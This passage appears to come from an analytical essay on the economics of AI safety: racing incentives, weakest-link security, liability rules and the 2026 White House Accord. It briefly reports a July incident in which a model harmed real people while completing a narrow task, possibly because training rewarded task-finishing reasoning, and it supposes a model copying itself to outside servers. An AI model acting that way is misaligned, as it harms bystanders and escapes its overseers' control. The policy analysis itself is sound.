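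The July incident partly supports this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both. AISI still gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Published warnings about a model's general tendencies had not led even an expert government tester to expect an attack on real people.

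But a developer still knows more than its buyers, including how long it tested a model, which tests it skipped and how it trained the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they couldn't confirm this without more information about the training. Disclosure would have helped their research, and it could also expose a developer that had done very little testing, even if nobody could calculate the probability of disaster from that.

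A developer may also have reasons to avoid learning about its model's faults. A test that finds a serious fault can delay a release, while a developer that never runs the test can truthfully say it knows of no such fault. If buyers can't tell how thoroughly a model was tested, the developer that tested more thoroughly loses sales and gains little. Underinvestment in safety may therefore explain some of what developers don't know about their models.

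## How much does racing reduce safety?

If the first company to reach a new level of capability keeps most of the customers, a month of extra safety testing could cost a developer far more in lost sales than in staff and computing power.

### Ship first, secure later

Software companies have long faced this pressure. An operating system has *network effects*, meaning it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Buyers want the system with the most programs, and programmers write for the system with the most buyers, so a small early lead can grow into dominance. Anderson argued in the 2001 paper that a company in such a market acts rationally when it ships early and fixes faults in later versions.

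Windows is the usual example. While Microsoft was fighting for the market, it needed other companies to write programs for Windows, and strict security controls would have made that harder. Windows 95 and 98 had very little protection. In January 2002, when Windows ran on the great majority of personal computers, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. A company with no serious rival loses few sales by shipping late, but dominance was probably not the only reason for the change. Worms had spread through Microsoft's software the year before, and customers were complaining.

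AI companies feel a similar urgency. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. This is evidence of pressure to release, but not that OpenAI cut safety work. There is little direct evidence of how racing affects safety, so economists have mostly relied on economic models.

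### An early model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

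A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to one is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins. With n equally placed teams, it wins with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

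s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness. A high μ makes everyone safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know:

| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
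|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this example, knowing rivals' positions makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. A leader that doesn't know where its rivals are has less reason to cut them.

Adding teams can reduce the danger of a race when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If the teams know everyone's capability, the same change raises it from 8 to 19 percent.

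Each team in this model makes a single choice, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The teams also cannot agree to wait while safety research catches up.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much racing reduces waiting. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability research. A developer therefore invests more in safety mainly by giving capability research a smaller share and finishing later.

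Every month of the takeoff carries some chance of a catastrophe, such as developers losing control of a model. The danger grows with capability and the speed of progress, and safety knowledge reduces it. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay therefore helps if the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra months raise it. A catastrophe wipes out every developer's business, whoever caused it.

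The developers also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end. Finishing early improves a developer's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize, since customers might switch to a later model. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

Suppose one of three developers considers finishing a month later. It would lose about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money would arrive later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize would worsen. But its two rivals would carry on as before, so its delay would remove only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove. It will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly dangers, by at least three times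 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. The general formula for this threshold is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here V is the hazard that a month's delay by everyone would remove, N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three developers. They finish together, so nobody's odds change. Another month is then worthwhile whenever V exceeds r, which is 0.25 percent, whereas the racing developer's threshold is 33 times as high.

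| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The rule that cuts the risk to 5.8 percent is close to a ban on capability research. Governments might find a year's delay easier to accept, but it would still leave the risk at 47 percent.

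Forcing developers to devote more computing power to safety would still leave a high risk of catastrophe if they kept racing. If each had to devote 25 percent to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. The developers would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. If they also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

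Gan attributes the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize for finishing early and to an externality, because a developer that speeds up endangers its rivals' businesses but ignores their losses. The two causes strengthen each other, so the share of the gap attributed to the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first.

If Gan removes the prize first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If the developers instead keep competing for the prize but count the full danger from their own research, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the prize after that closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. Gan repeats the exercise for a milder case, in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe:

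| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of gap closed by removing the prize first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of gap closed by removing the prize second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies for it. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, and set κ to produce that share. The model can only estimate how much difference a common rule would make if the assumptions were right, not how dangerous a race would be.

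The estimate of the prize's importance is also partly a residual, because Gan calculated how fast developers would go without the prize and attributed the rest of their speed to it. But developers might hurry because they think the danger is small. In the model, if the racing risk is below about 11.8 percent, developers put more than half of their computing power into capability research even without a prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably replies that the risk during a rapid takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, but that doesn't show that the people running AI companies believe it is.

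The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50 percent the best choice. The same total danger is concentrated in less time, so a developer avoids more exposure by hurrying through it. This is a limitation because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, developers in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as fast as the model allows, and removing the prize first still closes over 90 percent of the gap.

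The answer depends heavily on how much a month of delay helps. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is also a judgment from the AI Futures Project. If the pause left the risk above about 49 percent, the calibration would fail again. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

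Finally, the common rule in the model is the one that is best for the developers. Gan leaves out harm to everyone else, which would justify more delay, and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would justify less.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing the industry among more companies makes it less safe. In their model, companies split scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total, they devote more of it to speed.

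In this model, once the market passes a critical size, companies keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) even though they expect to lose from reaching it. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This might help explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, although they could also believe their own company would be more careful.

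The model is also a reason to be wary of rationing computer chips. When there are only a few companies, extra resources may let each put more into safety as well as speed, so a limit could make things worse.

In an earlier model, by contrast, one of the same economists finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless (Polborn 2025). Armstrong and colleagues also give an example in which five teams are safer than two, so it is hard to say in general whether mergers would reduce the risk. That depends on what rivals know about one another and on whether a new competitor brings its own resources or takes a share of everyone else's.

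### What one developer can achieve alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals kept going.

Gan's results give this argument some support. If one of the three developers cut its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of that 18-point drop would come from the developer's own cut, and only about 4 points from its rivals slowing down.

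By Gan's formulas, the developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1 percent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall by 18 percentage points, so "wouldn't help anyone" understates the benefit. A developer might accept its lower chance of winning if it cared enough about outsiders, but not if it cared only about profit.

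Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer has at stake apart from it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Nobody has measured that ratio for real AI companies, so neither model can predict how OpenAI or Google would have responded if Anthropic had kept its promise and paused.

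### Calls for a common pace

Some developers say they would rather slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

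In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow capability growth so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

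Bueno de Mesquita sees another possible motive for such appeals. A company may want industry-wide rules to relieve the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. That would be self-interested, but it could still benefit the public. Unlike a voluntary promise, a common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on voluntary promises. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

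The accord has no penalties, although its text says it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its legal status. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the deal as one in which the companies would press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

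Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't cover speed and each developer would gain as much as before from getting ahead. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more or better safety work. But in the model, developers use part of any safety improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but only to 66 percent after developers sped up.

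This is a prediction from a model, made within weeks of the signing. Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits or board committees would work. An auditor that persuaded a developer to postpone a dangerous release would slow the developer down, even though the accord sets no limit on speed.

Gan suggests an unusual alternative to a limit on speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and rushing would no longer help a developer win the prize. In the model, developers would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and companies would be strongly tempted to keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the developers published. Gan's model omits these rivals, which is a serious gap for any plan that covers only American companies.

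### When rivals have reason to slow down

Racing doesn't always reduce safety. Companies can compete for customers who want reliable products, and a large enough disaster would ruin the leader along with everyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when fear of such a disaster would be enough to slow two companies that care only about profit.

In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, and each company can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. AI poses no danger while it stays within the limit that safety research has reached. If either company goes beyond that limit, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the companies can watch each other and change speed at any time.

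Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Racing at speed 1 instead of keeping pace with safety at speed g gains a company 1 − g in capability per unit of time. If both race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. If the rate of disaster is below that, racing is worth the risk and both companies will race. If it is above (1 − g)α, even a company whose rival always races would gain by holding back for a while, so endless racing by both isn't stable. Between the two limits, the companies may end up either racing or keeping pace with safety. Both would prefer the second outcome, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

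For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the disaster rate is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. The limits are then 0.5 and 1, so at a disaster rate of 0.9 the companies might or might not end up in a permanent race. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same disaster rate would rule out a permanent race. Faster safety research helps because a company gives up less by waiting for it.

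*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries. It assumes that a country that races and wins has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a moratorium is completely safe. If two countries are evenly matched, and a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe 0, each can expect 1 − W/2 under a moratorium. Even if a country were certain to win by racing, it could expect only 0.85, so it would gain by breaking the moratorium only if W were more than 0.3. The argument is weaker if a government thinks coming second would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

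These results assume that the players agree on how great the danger is. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely will race even if its rival fears one. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also count only their own lost profits, so a danger the public would find intolerable may still be too small to make them slow down.

The companies also need to see what their rivals are doing. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could break an agreement and build a lead before anyone noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. When the danger is low, no amount of openness can sustain pacing, and when the danger is high enough, pacing can last however long the hidden period is.

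Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since their race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so being observed also deters cheating, because a company that speeds up knows its rival will do the same. Real developers release models every few months and follow one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic.

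Openness has a drawback even then. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company wants the other to stop first. With faster detection, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so at moderate levels of trust a little more openness can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. If each company strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both keep racing until a disaster occurs.

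Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could track models before release. The White House Accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't require the companies to publish the results. A developer could therefore pass its audit without its rivals learning how far ahead it was.

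## Is everyone only as safe as the least careful developer?

Even a developer that ignored the race might doubt that its precautions would achieve much while its rivals stayed careless. Because of this doubt, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped its earlier promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

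In a *weakest link* problem, everyone's protection depends on whoever takes the least care. Only some of the dangers from AI fit this description, and economic models suggest that a weakest link doesn't cause underinvestment by itself.

### Three ways of combining effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good don't always add up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, using the example of a walled city. If all the builders strengthen the same wall, the city's safety depends on their *total effort*. If the enemy can attack wherever the wall is lowest, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the *best shot*, the largest single effort.

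Applied to AI, Varian's model has each developer i choose an effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit. The developer gains vᵢ if the system works, so its expected payoff is

P(F(x))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, depending on the structure. P, the chance that the system works, rises with F, but each extra unit of F adds less than the one before.

When safety depends on the sum of all developers' efforts (total effort), the developer with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Once it has reached the level it prefers, no other developer gains by adding more, so the others free-ride. The same happens when safety depends only on the highest effort (best shot). When safety depends on the lowest effort (weakest link), no developer gains by exceeding that effort, so the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone.

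Adding developers therefore helps when efforts add up, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds safety cheap, but hurts when the minimum counts, because the group is also more likely to include one that finds safety expensive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework for frontier AI. If each of those 12 companies had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding safety unusually expensive, the chance that at least one did would be 72 percent, compared with 27 percent for a group of three.

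### An example with three developers

Suppose that P = 1 − e^(−x) and that three developers, A, B and C, each value success at 10. A unit of effort costs 1 for A and B but 5 for C, perhaps because C has less experienced staff.

A developer acting alone would add effort until 10e^(−x) = c. A and B would choose 2.30 units, for a 90 percent chance of success. C would choose only 0.69, for a 50 percent chance. In a weakest-link system, A and B have no reason to do more than C, so all three stop at 0.69.

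If the three developers acted as one, they would compare their combined gain of 30 from success with the combined cost of 7 when each adds a unit of effort. They would stop adding effort when 30e^(−x) = 7, at 1.46 units each and a 77 percent chance of success. If outsiders also valued success at 970, the best effort level for developers and outsiders together would satisfy 1,000e^(−x) = 7. At that level, each developer would make 4.96 units of effort, and the chance of success would be 99.3 percent.

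| Structure and costs | Success if each acts alone | Best for the three developers | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, costs 1, 1 and 5 | 50% | 77% | 99.3% |
| Weakest link, costs 1, 1 and 1 | 90% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Total effort or best shot, costs 1, 1 and 5 | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

The row with equal costs illustrates Varian's result that identical developers in a weakest-link system reach the level of safety that is best for them jointly, however many there are. None can free-ride, because the system gets safer only if they all do more. With three developers, each pays a third of the cost and gets a third of the benefit, so each wants the same level of safety as the group.

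Underinvestment in the original example therefore has two causes. Safety is more expensive for C than for the others, which lowers the chance of success from 77 to 50 percent. None of the three developers considers outsiders' losses, which explains the rest of the gap. The outsiders' stake is an invented number, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, also notes that the benefits of a developer's precautions go to society at large.

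The developers could solve part of the problem themselves. If all three moved from 0.69 to 1.46 units, C would be worse off by 1.1 but A and B would each be better off by 1.9, so A and B could pay C to make the extra effort. They could also teach C their methods. If that cut C's cost to 1, all three would choose 2.30 units without any payment. So a leading developer in a weakest-link system has a selfish reason to help a laggard with safety, although it might hesitate to help a competitor in a race.

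### Will everyone do their part?

Even identical developers may fail to reach the level of effort that would be best for them as a group. If A and B expect C to do nothing, they do nothing too, and C then has no reason to start. In the example, any shared level of effort between zero and 0.69 can persist for the same reason. Varian considers the highest of these levels the natural outcome because all the developers prefer it. It is the only outcome if they act in turn and can see what the others have done.

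Laboratory evidence supports this to some extent. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people free-rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, as the theory predicts. But the players took turns, which is the arrangement that most favours cooperation in a weakest-link game. AI developers, by contrast, do much of their safety work where other developers can't see it.

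Grossklags, Christin and Chuang are less optimistic in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008). In their model, players can spend money to protect the whole network or to limit their own losses, for example by making backups. If each of N players has a small chance ε of doing nothing for the network, the chance that at least one does nothing is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. When ε is 5 percent, this chance is 14 percent for three players and 46 percent for 12. As the group grows, even a rumour that one player will drop out can lead the others to limit their own losses instead of protecting the network.

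Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which each player knows only its own cost. Even if the players start out alike, the best outcome they can reach by acting independently is inefficient. So Varian's result for identical developers depends on them knowing they are identical.

### Strict liability and due care

Under *strict liability*, whoever is responsible for a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Varian finds that this works when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The court makes the developer with the lowest cost of effort, here the least-cost avoider, pay for the others' losses. The others make no effort because they know they will be compensated, and their effort isn't needed.

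In a weakest-link system, everyone's effort matters, so compensating some parties for failures can make the system less safe. Suppose A has to compensate B and C for any failure. B and C then receive 10 whether or not the system works, so they stop spending on safety. The lowest effort falls to zero, and nothing A does can prevent a failure.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of *due care*, and only developers that fall short of it pay for the others' losses. In the example, the court would set the standard at 4.96 units of effort. If the others met it, then for each unit it skipped, a developer would save 1 or 5 but its expected losses and damages would rise by at least 7. All three would therefore comply. A developer that complied would get no compensation from the others if the system failed anyway, so it would still have a reason to care about the outcome.

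The rule is hard to apply because the court has to work out the right level of care for a technology that its own makers don't fully understand. Compliance would also cost C about 25 to protect something it values at 10, so C might close down. In this example society would gain from the closure, even after losing C's 10, because A and B could reach 99.8 percent at a much lower total cost.

Varian's objection to strict liability is weaker when the victims are outsiders who have no part in building AI. They can't make the models safer, so compensating them doesn't cause anyone to take less care. If the three developers had to split the outsiders' losses of 970 equally, each would have 333 at stake. C would raise its effort to 4.20 units, A and B would match it, and the chance of success would be 98.5 percent. That assumes the developers could pay, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. But for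 third-party accidents, the dependence of safety on the least careful developer is not enough on its own to justify rejecting strict liability.

### Risks that add up

An accident at one developer can harm outsiders even if every other developer is careful. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 harmed Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The risk from such accidents is calculated differently from the risk in a weakest-link problem, although the two can look alike.

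Suppose one developer has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and two others have a 1 percent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 6.9 percent:

| Change | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
| The two careful developers cut their risk from 1% to 0.1% | 5.2% |
| The careless developer cuts its risk from 5% to 1% | 3.0% |

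The careless developer matters most, but the other two can still make the world safer. In a true weakest-link system, their extra work would achieve nothing until the careless one improved.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines how such risks affect a company's incentive to protect itself. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 reached the plane from Malta by way of Frankfurt and London.

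In their example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own baggage. It also has a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which would lose 1,000 too. Screening costs 185 and removes both dangers. The table gives one airline's expected cost:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
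| This airline doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline should screen if and only if the other does. Screening is normally worth 200 to an airline, but only 180 if there is a 10 percent chance that a bomb from the other airline will destroy the plane anyway.

If screening costs less than 180, each airline buys it whatever the other does. Between 180 and 200, either both or neither may end up screening, so persuading one is enough to bring in the other. Between 200 and 280, neither will screen, although both would be better off if both did. Persuading one airline would not bring in the other, so getting both to screen takes a binding rule or some other outside pressure.

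With more than two companies, the result depends on how far the harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so the value of screening hardly changes as the number of airlines grows. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so protecting one computer is worth less when more of the others are unprotected. With the same 20 and 10 percent chances, that protection is worth 162 if two others are unprotected, but only 63 if 11 are. A catastrophe that ruined the whole AI industry would be more like the virus.

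Rivals' carelessness is still a poor excuse for a developer to neglect precautions, unless the rivals are very dangerous. If each of 11 rivals had a 1 percent chance of ruining the industry, a developer's precautions would be worth about 90 percent as much to it as they would if the rivals posed no risk. If each had a 10 percent chance, they would be worth only 31 percent as much. Outsiders would benefit from the precautions in either case.

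Companies also differ in their costs and risks. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when a change by some companies can tip the others into investing, or start a cascade in which one follows another. This matters for a company such as Anthropic, which hopes to spread its recommendations partly by setting an example. An example can help if rivals would invest once they knew others would too, but not if they would lose money on safety even when everyone else invested.

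Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and have its members refuse bags from airlines that didn't comply. AI developers could also exclude a careless rival from an association, but that wouldn't protect them from the rival's accidents.

### Stolen and openly released models

Theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model, is closer to a true weakest-link problem. If several developers have equally capable models, a thief needs only one and can choose the easiest target. Google DeepMind (2025) calls securing the weights a collective-action problem, because one developer's protection is worth much less to society if other developers lack it.

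To the developers themselves, theft looks more like the *weakest target* game that Grossklags and colleagues describe, in which the attacker harms only the least protected player. Each player wants to be slightly better protected than somebody else, which may encourage spending on security, but each is also content for the thief to rob another player instead. The public is no safer if the thief steals a similar model from another company.

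The least careful developer also matters less when models differ in capability. A thief who wants the most capable model has to steal it from whoever has it, so the leader's security is valuable even if every other developer is careless. How much the leader should spend depends on the thief. In Varian's model of attack and defence, if the defender has a lower ratio of cost to benefit than the attacker, it can do just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to spend as much as it can and still faces attacks. A government that badly wants a model might have the lower ratio.

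Open release can make the safeguards on other models less useful, because once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, criminals can use it instead of better-protected ones. The level of protection therefore depends on the most permissive developer with the relevant capability. But existing safeguards still help until someone releases a comparable model, and a delay may give hospitals or software companies time to prepare.

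Some developers' policies take other developers' safeguards into account. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models a global public good and notes that some safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. When deciding whether it can release a model, Google may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are publicly available. If they are, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

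OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises the clause for making OpenAI more tolerant of dangerous releases, and treats it as support for the view that developers will race to the bottom without regulation.

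In a weakest-link system, lowering a safeguard to match a careless rival would save money and harm nobody. A self-interested developer does this in Varian's model. But where risks add up, the same decision creates a new danger on top of the rival's. A developer therefore needs to judge correctly which situation it is in, but it has a financial reason to mistake additive risks for a weakest-link system. OpenAI's conditions would limit such mistakes if the company kept to them.

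Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its own models if necessary. This could help when developers are each waiting for the others to act first. But the promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless.

### Safety research and emergency plans

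Shared safety research is closer to best shot, because one developer's published method can serve all the others. Hirshleifer found that underprovision tends to be worse with best shot than when contributions add up. In the three-developer example, A or B would do all the research and stop at a 10 percent chance of failure, while the best level of research for everyone would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent.

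When several developers' findings add together, a developer can also free ride by delaying. Varian shows that a developer able to commit first can sometimes refuse to contribute and leave the work to the others. The result is never more reliable than if they had all chosen at the same time, and it can be less reliable.

A published method also helps only where developers adopt it. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard works much better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. It doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Best shot may therefore describe how safeguards are discovered, but their use depends on each developer, including the least willing.

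Developers also have little reason to prepare for emergencies that begin elsewhere. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how everyone would respond if prevention failed. For instance, a model might copy itself to outside servers before anyone has agreed who should warn the cloud companies or shut the servers down.

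Preparedness is a public good. Many people would benefit from it, but the costs fall on whoever slows development, limits a product or keeps people and equipment on standby. Mengesha adds that a company may prefer to keep its plans vague, because a clear threshold for action reduces its managers' freedom and weakens its position in negotiations with regulators. The company also has to choose the threshold well, because people stop believing its warnings if it acts on false alarms, and the harm spreads if it waits too long.

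Emergency preparation fits more than one of Varian's structures. Medical supplies from different organisations add up, but a plan to cut off a runaway model could fail if a single cloud company kept running the model. Uncertainty about what others will do makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know how much warming would trigger a catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

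Mengesha proposes a public register of plans for responding to hypothetical emergencies. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or publicly owned computing power, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

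The proposal would directly address uncertainty about what others will do, and a small version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. It would do less about the cost of standby staff and equipment, which is why the rewards and bonds matter. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file detailed plans they had neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Regular exercises could reveal a missing phone number or an untrained team, but they would be a weaker test of whether a company would shut down a profitable model.

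## Does reliance on a few models create a shared point of failure?

If thousands of businesses build on the same model, a single fault in it can stop them all on the same day, even if its developer was careful. Losses that occur together because they share a cause are called *correlated losses*. Security specialists debated a similar risk with Windows more than 20 years ago.

### The case against one operating system

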